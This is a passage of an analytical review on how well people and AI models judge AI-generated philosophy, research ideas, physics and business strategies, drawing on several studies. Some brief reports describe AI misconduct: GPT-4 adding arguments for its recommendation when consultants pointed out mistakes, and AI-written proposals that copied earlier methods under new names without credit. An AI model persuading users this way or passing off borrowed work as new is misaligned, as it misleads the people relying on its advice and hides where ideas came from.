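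Another difficulty is practical and may be worse. Human authorship is useful evidence only if readers can establish it, and referees usually judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Eli Alshanetsky warned on Daily Nous that without a public method of verification, a rule requiring human authors would depend on honesty pledges and on reviewers' private sense of what sounds human. One commenter cited a study of 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed any AI assistance, which suggests that pledges wouldn't work well. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that journals increasingly ask authors to disclose such help while the profession thinks less of those who do, so authors have most reason to hide it when it was substantial.

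### Difficult passages no longer get the benefit of the doubt

Some philosophers say AI has already changed how they read. A commenter called "Meme" gave Claude a half-finished paper to continue and occasionally couldn't follow the reasoning in its continuation. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and was worth working through, but didn't have that confidence in Claude. Jessie Ewesmont had the same experience and described the annoyance of struggling with a difficult text and later discovering that it was AI-generated nonsense.

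This is the reverse of Sperber's guru effect, in which readers credit a trusted author with a depth they can't find on the page. Readers who give up sooner will waste less time on nonsense, but they will also abandon more good work that is difficult, because their threshold has risen (in signal detection terms) and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone has become better at telling the two apart. Meme at least knew that Claude had written the passage. A reader who isn't sure who wrote a passage may be just as suspicious of human authors, which would probably hurt unknown philosophers with difficult ideas the most.

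### A referee's list of warning signs

Referees sometimes feel sure that they are reading AI-written text. In *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas* (2026), the philosopher Lavinia Marin lists four signs that an AI model shaped a paper's reasoning. She focuses on ideas because many journals let authors use AI to polish their prose, so machine-like wording no longer shows that an author broke the rules.

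An AI-written paper may claim a gap in the literature that nobody could confirm or deny, such as that no study has explained a topic "comprehensively." It may criticise existing work without naming any. It may take two opposed views, agree a little with each, and present a tiny compromise between them as a major step. Or it may rest entirely on newly invented terms without showing how they clarify earlier discussions. Marin attributes these faults to language models learning from published papers, which always claim to be novel and keep proposing distinctions, so that the models reproduce the claims of novelty without identifying which contributions matter.

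Marin admits that inexperienced authors do all these things, and that analytic philosophers have drawn very small distinctions for centuries. She therefore gives weight to the compromise only when the first two signs are also present, since someone who cares enough to write about a tiny point should know the debate around it. She thinks all four signs together are a good indication of AI.

Marin's list is one referee's view, and she reports no test of it on papers whose origin was known. It could easily seem more accurate than it is, because a referee who identifies AI papers by their faults will never notice the good ones and will keep believing that AI papers are bad. But a referee doesn't always need to know whether AI wrote a paper. Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), wrote that when he suspects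 AI, the paper generally has defects that would lead him to reject it from a human author too. In one recent submission, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. Marin's signs can likewise be treated as reasons to reject a paper whoever wrote it, though a well-made AI paper would still leave the referee with a problem.

### Agreeing with a machine about morality

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) asked readers whether a human or an AI had written short justifications of moral and everyday choices, and whether they agreed with them. The details below come from an earlier version, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). People and models from the GPT-3.5 family answered 60 questions, such as whether it is appropriate to push one person off a bridge to save five from a runaway boxcar, and explained their answers. Another 230 people,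 recruited online, each judged a selection of the answers, earning five cents for each author they correctly identified as human or AI.

The readers correctly told human answers from AI ones 64% of the time with one model and 71% with a newer one, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers had the older model's answers shortened and added a few typos, accuracy fell below 60%. Overall, the readers agreed with human answers no more than with AI ones, and in the hardest moral cases they preferred the AI's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not they were right about that.

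Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. They may be right, but the same people answered both questions about the same text, so someone who disliked an argument for pushing the man off the bridge might have decided for that reason that a machine wrote it. The earlier version discusses a similar possibility, that people attribute judgments they already agree with to a human. An experiment that randomly labeled texts "human" or "AI" would separate the two explanations.

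Readers can judge a text before they form a belief about who wrote it. A philosophy PhD student quoted in Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* at first appreciated two referees' comments on a rejected paper, and reconsidered only when someone else suspected that AI had written one of the reports.

The researchers showed ordinary readers answers that were a few sentences long and came from models that are now obsolete. They asked the readers only whether they agreed with an answer, not how well it was argued.

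### A competition for AI philosophers

In the AI Philosophy Competition, at least a dozen philosophers will judge the quality of essays written mainly by AI. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI’s Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore, want to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way other philosophers can follow. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. They could give the AI some guidance, and had to report how each essay was produced. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 will reward creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

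An essay that impressed these judges would show that AI, with some help, can write philosophy that leading philosophers think is good. Daniel Greco, who is on the panel, wrote in comments on Daily Nous that important philosophical results from AI should be published, as they are in mathematics, but that this was "very much not what I'm seeing so far." It would be informative if the entries changed his mind. The reports on method should also give some idea of which techniques help, and if the organisers publish the individual marks, readers can see how far the judges agreed.

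The winners won't be typical of what AI writes, because entrants can generate many drafts and submit the ones that look best. As with any selection by ratings, the winners' lead may partly reflect appeal rather than quality. If the essays are disappointing, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the models, the entrants' methods or the modest prizes. The rules allow human guidance, so a brilliant idea might have come from the entrant, and the only evidence will be the entrant's own report.

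The judges also know that every entry is mostly AI-written. They might mark the essays down for it, as Garcia and colleagues' results would suggest, or be generous because they expected worse. The announced design includes no human essays for comparison. The organisers could add some, along with a few essays written to be fluent but empty, leave them all unlabelled, and ask each judge to mark every essay independently. They could then see whether these philosophers can tell empty work from serious work when they don't know the source. They still wouldn't learn whether the winning essay's conclusion was true, or whether AI ought to do philosophy in the way human philosophers would endorse.

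## How well do people judge AI research ideas, theories and strategies?

Nobody will be able to check the verdicts in the AI philosophy competition. When experts rate a proposed experiment, however, somebody can later run it to check their ratings. Physicists can also test a new theory on cases whose answers they already know. A few researchers have used such checks to find out how accurate people's first judgments of AI work were.

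### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, such as reducing social bias in language models. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting a model, so that someone could later test them cheaply. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those in a tournament.

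A language model rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas). The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. However, the human ideas weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

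There were already signs that these scores might not mean much. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and measured how well the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers at two large conferences, who could read finished papers with results, reached 66% and 72%. Reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

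### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had other researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher received a random idea within their chosen topics and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and they wrote up the results in a short paper. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

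| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | AI lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | +0.87, −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | +1.25, −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | +1.17, −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | +0.79, −0.56 |

Someone choosing projects from the proposals alone would have preferred the AI ideas, but after seeing the results would, if anything, have preferred the human ones. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, because 43 projects are too few to establish a difference of that size. The AI ideas' scores also fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance. The second panel may have been stricter than the first, but it also scored the human ideas, which lost only 0.6 points overall and so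 serve as the control group that the academic hoaxes lacked. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Ideation-Execution Gap* reports the same findings.

Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop when measured again. The AI ideas that researchers carried out happened to have high first scores. Among the ideas carried out, the AI ones led the human ones by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, but among all the ideas in the first study they led by only 0.4 to 0.5. Since the first reviewers agreed so little, much of the extra lead may have been luck. Starting from the smaller lead, the swing on effectiveness would be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still large, and the AI ideas still end up behind.

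Changes to the experiments explain little of the fall. Six of the AI ideas had called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. This hurt at least one idea, whose first reviewers had been excited about the native speakers. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones. The researchers spent somewhat less time on AI ideas (94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas), although the second panel rated the code for both equally good.

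The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the first panel, judging ideas on paper, often gave them credit for results they didn't have yet. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out." The second panel, which saw the results, gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because the method did little better than prompting the model to show empathy. Its reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements, which the first panel had almost entirely overlooked.

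The way the agent chose ideas may have made this worse. Picking the most impressive of 200 candidates favours ideas that look good as well as ideas that are good, whereas most of the human writers submitted the first decent idea they had. A model trained on the first panel's scores would learn to write proposals that reviewers assume will work. The results come from one narrow kind of research and a model more than two years old, so current models may do much better, but the problem with the first panel's judgment doesn't depend on the model. In philosophy, there would have been no results for a second panel to use to correct the first panel's scores.

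### Ideas that only looked new

The AI ideas' clearest advantage as written proposals was novelty, which a reader can check without running an experiment. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' code, four proposals those researchers had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

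The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a method that either matched one or two earlier papers point by point or borrowed a significant part from two or three. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. The share is 36% if it includes cases in which those researchers couldn't be reached. None of the documents credited their sources.

Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification," proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its method was that of a 2023 paper with the parts renamed. For instance, the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix," a table of how similar the answers are to one another, became a "resonance graph." The expert reviewers in the first study missed this, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue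 that an idea wasn't new. It is much harder to find a source when the proposal shares none of its vocabulary.

Telling experts to assume plagiarism will make them more suspicious, which alone would lead them to accuse original work as well. Gupta and Pruthi addressed much of this problem by checking with the original authors, who in four cases lowered the expert's similarity score by two points or more on the five-point scale. The study still has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI copies more than people do. Human researchers may also reinvent a method without knowing it. The study does show that expert reviewers can wrongly believe an idea is new even when the evidence against it is already in print.

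Software was little help in detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise existing papers as new proposals, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 they submitted. Language models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given the original paper, but did much worse when they had to find it themselves.

### Well-presented proposals that reviewers expect to fail

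More recent models write better proposals, and reviewers seem less willing to assume that the methods will work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research. Eleven experienced reviewers then assessed 96 of these proposals and 96 papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which.

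| Score (0 to 100) | Human papers | AI proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |

Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the six models, lowers the AI averages. Without it, the proposals would average about 64 for presentation, slightly above the human papers, but only 53 for expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but reviewers thought they were less feasible and less likely to succeed. These differences are evidence that the quality of a proposal's presentation is not a good guide to whether its method will work.

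The reviewers' ratings of expected success are only predictions, and nobody carried out the AI proposals to check them, so they don't show that reviewers have learned to see through good presentation. The human documents were also published papers, so the researchers had probably already dropped many ideas that didn't work. Si and colleagues had compared AI ideas with ones that people mostly thought of on the spot, which are much easier to beat.

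The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers. Some of the gap in ratings could therefore come from the anti-AI bias that Garcia and colleagues reported for moral arguments. But a general dislike of AI would not easily explain why the gap was so much larger for expected success than for presentation.

Zhong and colleagues also compared proposals that shared an idea with some 2026 paper and proposals that no paper matched. Reviewers gave the matched proposals 54 for expected success and the unmatched ones 47. This is some evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker, but they might still be good directions that human researchers overlooked, because reviewers may underrate an approach that nobody has published on yet. Researchers would have to try the proposals to find out.

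Some AI proposals work when people try them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained a small model to propose research resembling what people later published. In 60 comparisons with proposals derived from real papers, expert graduate students preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the human one 25 times, with 10 ties. The researchers then carried out two of the model's proposals with a coding agent's help. One raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 4%, and the other improved a way of merging models. We can't tell from two successes how many of the other proposals would have failed.

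### A physics test proposed by GPT-5

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters B*. His *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes the paper as probably the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, GPT-5. Hsu used one model to propose ideas and another to check them. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he warned that working with AI is like having a "brilliant but unreliable genius" for a colleague, whose mistakes even experts can miss.

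*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) is about a possible change to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, the rule for how a system changes over time is linear, meaning that it doesn't depend on the system's state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear rules, which do depend on the state, and other physicists soon found that such rules would allow signals to travel faster than light. Hsu tries to determine which nonlinear rules conflict with relativity.

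The test that GPT-5 proposed starts from the fact that relativity has no single correct way to divide spacetime into successive moments. Take two places, x and y, too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available. A physicist can move the description of the world forward a little at x and then at y, or the other way round, and the result should be the same. In symbols,

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

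where |Ψ⟩ is the state of the world, each δ/δσ is a small step forward at one place, and the square brackets mean the difference between taking the steps in one order and in the other. For linear theories this is a standard condition from the middle of the last century. The new idea was to work out what it requires of nonlinear ones. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who examined the paper in *AI's First Physics Paper*, notes that Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint about where to look, but thought the idea neat and apparently original.

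Hsu tries the test on three nonlinear rules. Two make events at one place depend on averages over other places, and both fail. The third resembles Weinberg's original proposal, in which events at a place depend only on an average at that same place. This third rule passes, as long as measurements at distant places give the same results in either order, a condition called microcausality. This is awkward because physicists had known for decades that Weinberg's proposal allows signals faster than light.

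Hsu's attempt to remove this exception is the disputed step. Under a linear rule, the same transformation moves every state forward in time, and it preserves microcausality. Under a nonlinear rule, the transformation differs from state to state, so Hsu argues that microcausality "need not hold at later times" even if it holds at the start. He concludes that the local rule fails the test after all. But he has shown only that microcausality might fail, not that it does. Kajuri considered the argument inconclusive and suspected that microcausality survives.

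Diósi (2026) goes further in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* and gives a short proof that the local rule passes the test. A small step forward at y can't change the average at a distant x, so the extra term that nonlinearity adds to the test is zero. On this account, Hsu's central claim is wrong.

The physicist Oppenheim (2025) explains in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* that the test instead detects nonlocal rules, whether or not they are linear. Under a nonlocal rule, events at one place depend directly on conditions at another.

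| Rule | Nonlinear? | Nonlocal? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | No | No | Passes |
| A linear rule linking distant places | No | Yes | Fails |
| Weinberg's type of rule | Yes | No | Passes |
| Hsu's other two nonlinear rules | Yes | Yes | Fails |

According to Oppenheim, the test leaves out entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles that always have opposite spins. Bob's particle is equally likely to be up or down, so its average spin is zero, and a force that depends on this average does nothing. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, the average for Bob's becomes −1 and the force switches on, however far away he is. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified this kind of problem around 1990, and Hsu cites both.

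Hsu replied in the comments on *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim's earlier blog post about the paper, that physicists still propose nonlinear theories. He said that one of them, by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, is supposed to escape Gisin and Polchinski's objection but fails the new test, so the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. This is a reasonable defence of having another test, and Kajuri also thinks the test could be useful for catching nonlocality hidden in a complicated theory. But Hsu's reply doesn't repair the step about microcausality, and Oppenheim thinks Gisin and Polchinski's objection does apply to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory.

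Kajuri raised a separate objection, citing a 1994 result that the equation behind the test breaks down in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that the result concerns change over long periods, whereas the test uses only tiny steps. The critics also partly disagree with each other about Weinberg's type of rule. Oppenheim says it violates the symmetry of relativity, while Diósi says it keeps the symmetry and loses only causality.

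Oppenheim's first judgment was too generous. In the original version of the blog post, he called the paper unnecessary because physicists already knew the answer, but he gave no reason to doubt its mathematics. He added the more serious criticism on 7 December, after a closer look. By then Hsu, the models he used as checkers and the journal's reviewers had all missed the error. Three newer models that Oppenheim asked to review the paper also missed it until he pointed it out.

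The error was discovered because physicists had a case with a known answer. Anyone who knew that Weinberg's proposal allows faster-than-light signals could ask why it passes the test, and the paper reports that result, followed by an attempt to explain it away. Philosophers also test principles on examples, but they have far fewer ones on which everyone agrees.

### Strategies and their results

Business strategies are eventually tested in practice, but researchers have mostly compared AI-written strategies with expert opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This result is based on ratings, because no company carried out the AI-written plans and so nobody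 could see whether the businesses would have survived.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had language models compare business models, 60 in each of two studies. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble those of human experts. Combining evaluations doesn't help if the experts and the AI models overrate the same weak plans, and their agreement can't rule that out.

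Trying to check a strategy may also leave people too convinced of it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants questioned its answers or pointed out mistakes, the model often gave more arguments for its recommendation instead of correcting it. A consultant who can't verify the recommendation independently may take the added arguments as a sign that it has survived scrutiny.

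Waiting for results is a better test, but it requires a large sample. Suppose that 60% of ventures following AI plans succeed, compared with 50% of those following human plans. A study would need nearly 400 ventures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Judgments of research ideas are easier to test when the experiments are small, because researchers can run all of them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read recent papers, propose follow-up experiments, rank them and predict which would reach a target set in advance. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' predictions were better than a simple base rate. Their top choices were the most valuable experiments more often than random picks would have been, but there was no evidence that they were better than the experiments the models had written first. Three AI models, two of them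 among the six being tested, judged how valuable each experiment was, so this part of the test still relies on ratings.

Even with results available, whether a proposal counted as a success depended on its target. Four of the proposals tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. In three, the target was a difference of 5 percentage points, and the results met it. In the fourth, the target was 8 points, and the result missed it, although the AI reviewers read all four results as support for the same idea.

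## Can AI models do the judging instead?

People can't read everything AI models write, so developers increasingly have other models judge it. The reward model in RLHF is already such a judge, and three AI models judged the value of the experiments in rTaste. A model can cheaply apply the same instructions to thousands of papers. That would make oversight much easier if the model could tell good work from empty work at least as well as the people it replaces.

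### Rating nonsense

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the pseudo-profound sentences that Pennycook and colleagues had shown to people. On average, GPT-4 rated their profoundness 3.70 out of 5, while people rated it 2.56. Thirty newly generated sentences received similar ratings, so familiarity with the published ones can't explain the result.

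GPT-4 mainly showed what signal detection theory calls response bias, because it rated motivational quotations and mundane statements higher than people did by about as much as it overrated the nonsense. Most of the smaller models had the worse problem of overrating nonsense in particular. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but putting a few examples in the prompt lowered its ratings of the nonsense to about the human level and left its other ratings unchanged. The examples improved its discrimination on this test, although they may have taught it only to mark down a certain vocabulary. A version of Llama 2 with RLHF gave higher ratings than the version without it. This hints that training on human approval makes models give higher ratings, but the evidence is from a single pair of models.

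More elaborate nonsense can still get high marks from newer models. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher for literary quality, even with their reasoning features turned on. One passage they rated highly ended with "Photons whispering prayers." Adding nonsense to an argument could also make the models judge it more or less favorably.

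Generous marking can't explain this, because a generous reader would have given the plain version higher marks too. But the plain version is very flat, and a person rating literary quality might also prefer something stranger. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, doubted that people differ much from the models. Testing that would require human ratings of the same texts.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment," which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the model could score better on a later test with the same phrases without judging writing any better.

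### Objecting to nonsensical questions

Peter Gostev's benchmark BullshitBench tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, three other models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance of the nonsense, and they agree roughly 80% of the time. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until about mid-2025, models accepted such questions at least half the time. Late that year, new versions of Claude began to object more than 70% of the time.

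That is a large change, but some of it may be in how models respond rather than in how well they detect nonsense. A critique titled *BullshitBench v2*, which examined 8,000 answers to the benchmark's 100 questions, argues that the scoring mixes up detecting nonsense with bluntly refusing to engage with it. A model that sees the problem and tries to work out what the user meant could score lower than one that simply refuses. One of the three graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also among the top scorers, so its grades may favor its own style. The score also has the same weakness as a hoax without a control group, because it doesn't show how often a model objects to sensible questions.

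### Stricter instructions

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on both good and bad work. It used 1,099 research plans taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, with the results removed. The conference's reviewers had given 641 of the papers high marks for soundness and the other 458 low marks. Twelve models judged whether each plan was sound, first under ordinary instructions and then under strict instructions to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

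| Judge and instructions | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.49 | +0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.33 | −1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 1.01 | +0.08 |

The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the published percentages with the earlier formulas. The strict instructions moved the models' thresholds a long way, but the models became no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had approved nearly everything, and the strict instructions brought its threshold close to neutral, which is useful even though its discrimination didn't improve.

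The labels aren't quite a fair test of the models, because they came from conference reviewers who had seen the results, which the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the plans that the researchers considered unsound.

### Choosing between safety proposals

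In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, then wrote new ones in response. Filtering left 45 questions, each with three AI-written proposals.

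Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs on each question didn't confer, so Baig and colleagues could measure how often a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other.

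| Judgments included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Final set | 77% | 85 |

The rise from 53% to 68% depended on both discussion and confidence. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and when researchers reported only medium confidence, agreement fell from 49% to 42%. For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, including pairs written for different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

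The 77% is an estimate because often no single researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals. It was calculated by randomly drawing one of those two researchers' scores for each proposal and checking which was higher. In the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Filtering in this way is sensible for getting reliable labels, but it selects the easy cases. Somebody deciding which projects to fund also has to decide the harder ones, where these researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Recordings of their discussions suggest why. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, problems that more care would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might settle those.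 But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and there may be no right way to weigh them.

### How good is 60%?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 55 of 92 pairs (60%), and the worst matched about 41%. A model that guessed would match 46 pairs on average, give or take about nine, so the best result is right at the edge of what guessing could produce.

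A single guesser would get 55 or more right about 4% of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 55 about half the time. Many of the pairs also share a proposal, so they contain less information than 92 separate tests would. The result is weak evidence that any model had the researchers' taste.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. Baig and colleagues also report that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct out of the other 18, fewer than guessing would usually produce. They suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which the instructions told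 both people and models not to focus on. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. If this explanation is right, the models were responding to a real difference between the proposals but rewarding the wrong thing, which should be easier to correct than guessing.

Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped less, improving some models' scores but not others'. Models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher tended to like. Baig and colleagues still think future models could do as well as people.

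Some critics thought neither the people nor the models had enough time. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens before answering. The comparison was also between models working alone and researchers who could revise their scores after talking to a colleague. We don't know how either would do with a day to think.

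### From agreement to accuracy

All of these scores measure agreement with other people's preferences. Getting from agreement to accuracy takes further assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that two judges each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If A is the agreement rate and the judges do at least as well as chance, this gives

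p = ½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

| Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

The implied accuracies are higher than the agreement rates because two good judges still disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. When agreement is low, though, a small error in the agreement rate changes the implied accuracy a lot. The 53% agreement rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the implied accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 70%.

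On the same assumptions, 87% of the labels in the final set are right, so a perfect judge would agree with only 87% of them. Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, which would imply that it judges correctly about 64% of the time.

This inference fails if the researchers share a bias. Suppose researchers choose the proposal on the more fashionable topic 87% of the time, and that fashion has nothing to do with quality. Two of them will still agree 77% of the time, but each will be right only half the time. If fashionable proposals are usually worse, the researchers will agree just as often but be right less than half the time. All ten researchers in TASTE came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they probably share some preferences, and we can't tell from the agreement rate whether those preferences favour better proposals.

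The same problem arises when several models judge together. In rTaste, Kanke gave AI agents a recent paper whose appendix contained a correctness argument. The four larger models each worked on it twice, once as a single agent and once as a team, and all eight times they first proposed the same check of that argument. The check may well have been good, but models with such similar habits will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them would provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

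### Training a judge on journals' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used decisions that journals had already made instead of collecting new opinions. They reduced 120 published management papers to short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing. Judges then had to say which of four journal tiers each paper came from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

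| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11 models | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Four models trained on journals' past decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, and the editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Neither career stage nor confidence predicted which experts did well. In TASTE, confident researchers agreed more with other researchers, but this study measured agreement with journals, so the two results don't contradict each other.

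The general-purpose models scored low partly because of where they set their thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest. When three of the others had to choose between two pitches, they picked the one from the better journal 74–79% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a trained model. A judge can't be lenient to both pitches in a pair, so this test better measures how well it can tell stronger pitches from weaker ones. TASTE also used pairs, so leniency can't explain the poor scores there.

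The trained models learned from 4,479 management pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published them. A model trained to reason before answering scored 40.3%, lower than one trained to give the label directly. In the eight social sciences that Gong and colleagues studied, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

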